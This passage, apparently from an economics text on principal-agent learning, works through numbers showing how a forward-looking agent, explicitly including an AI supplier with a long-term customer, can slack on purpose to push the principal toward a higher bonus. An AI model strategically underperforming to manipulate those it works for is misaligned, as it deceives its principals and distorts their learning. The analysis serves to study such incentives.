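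None of these models has an agent who looks ahead while the principal is learning. This is reasonable when there is a new worker each round, because no worker stays long enough to benefit. It is much less reasonable for one employee, or for one AI supplier who deals with the same customer for years. The risk-neutral agent in the example works hard for a bonus of 50, which leaves him 20 after his costs. Suppose that he slacks whenever the bonus is below 65. A principal who learns only from profits will find that 65 earns her 28 and that nothing lower earns more than 24, so she will settle on 65, and he will keep 32. He loses almost nothing by slacking while she learns, since at a bonus of 50 he does equally well either way, and at 60 he gives up only 4 in each round that she tries it.
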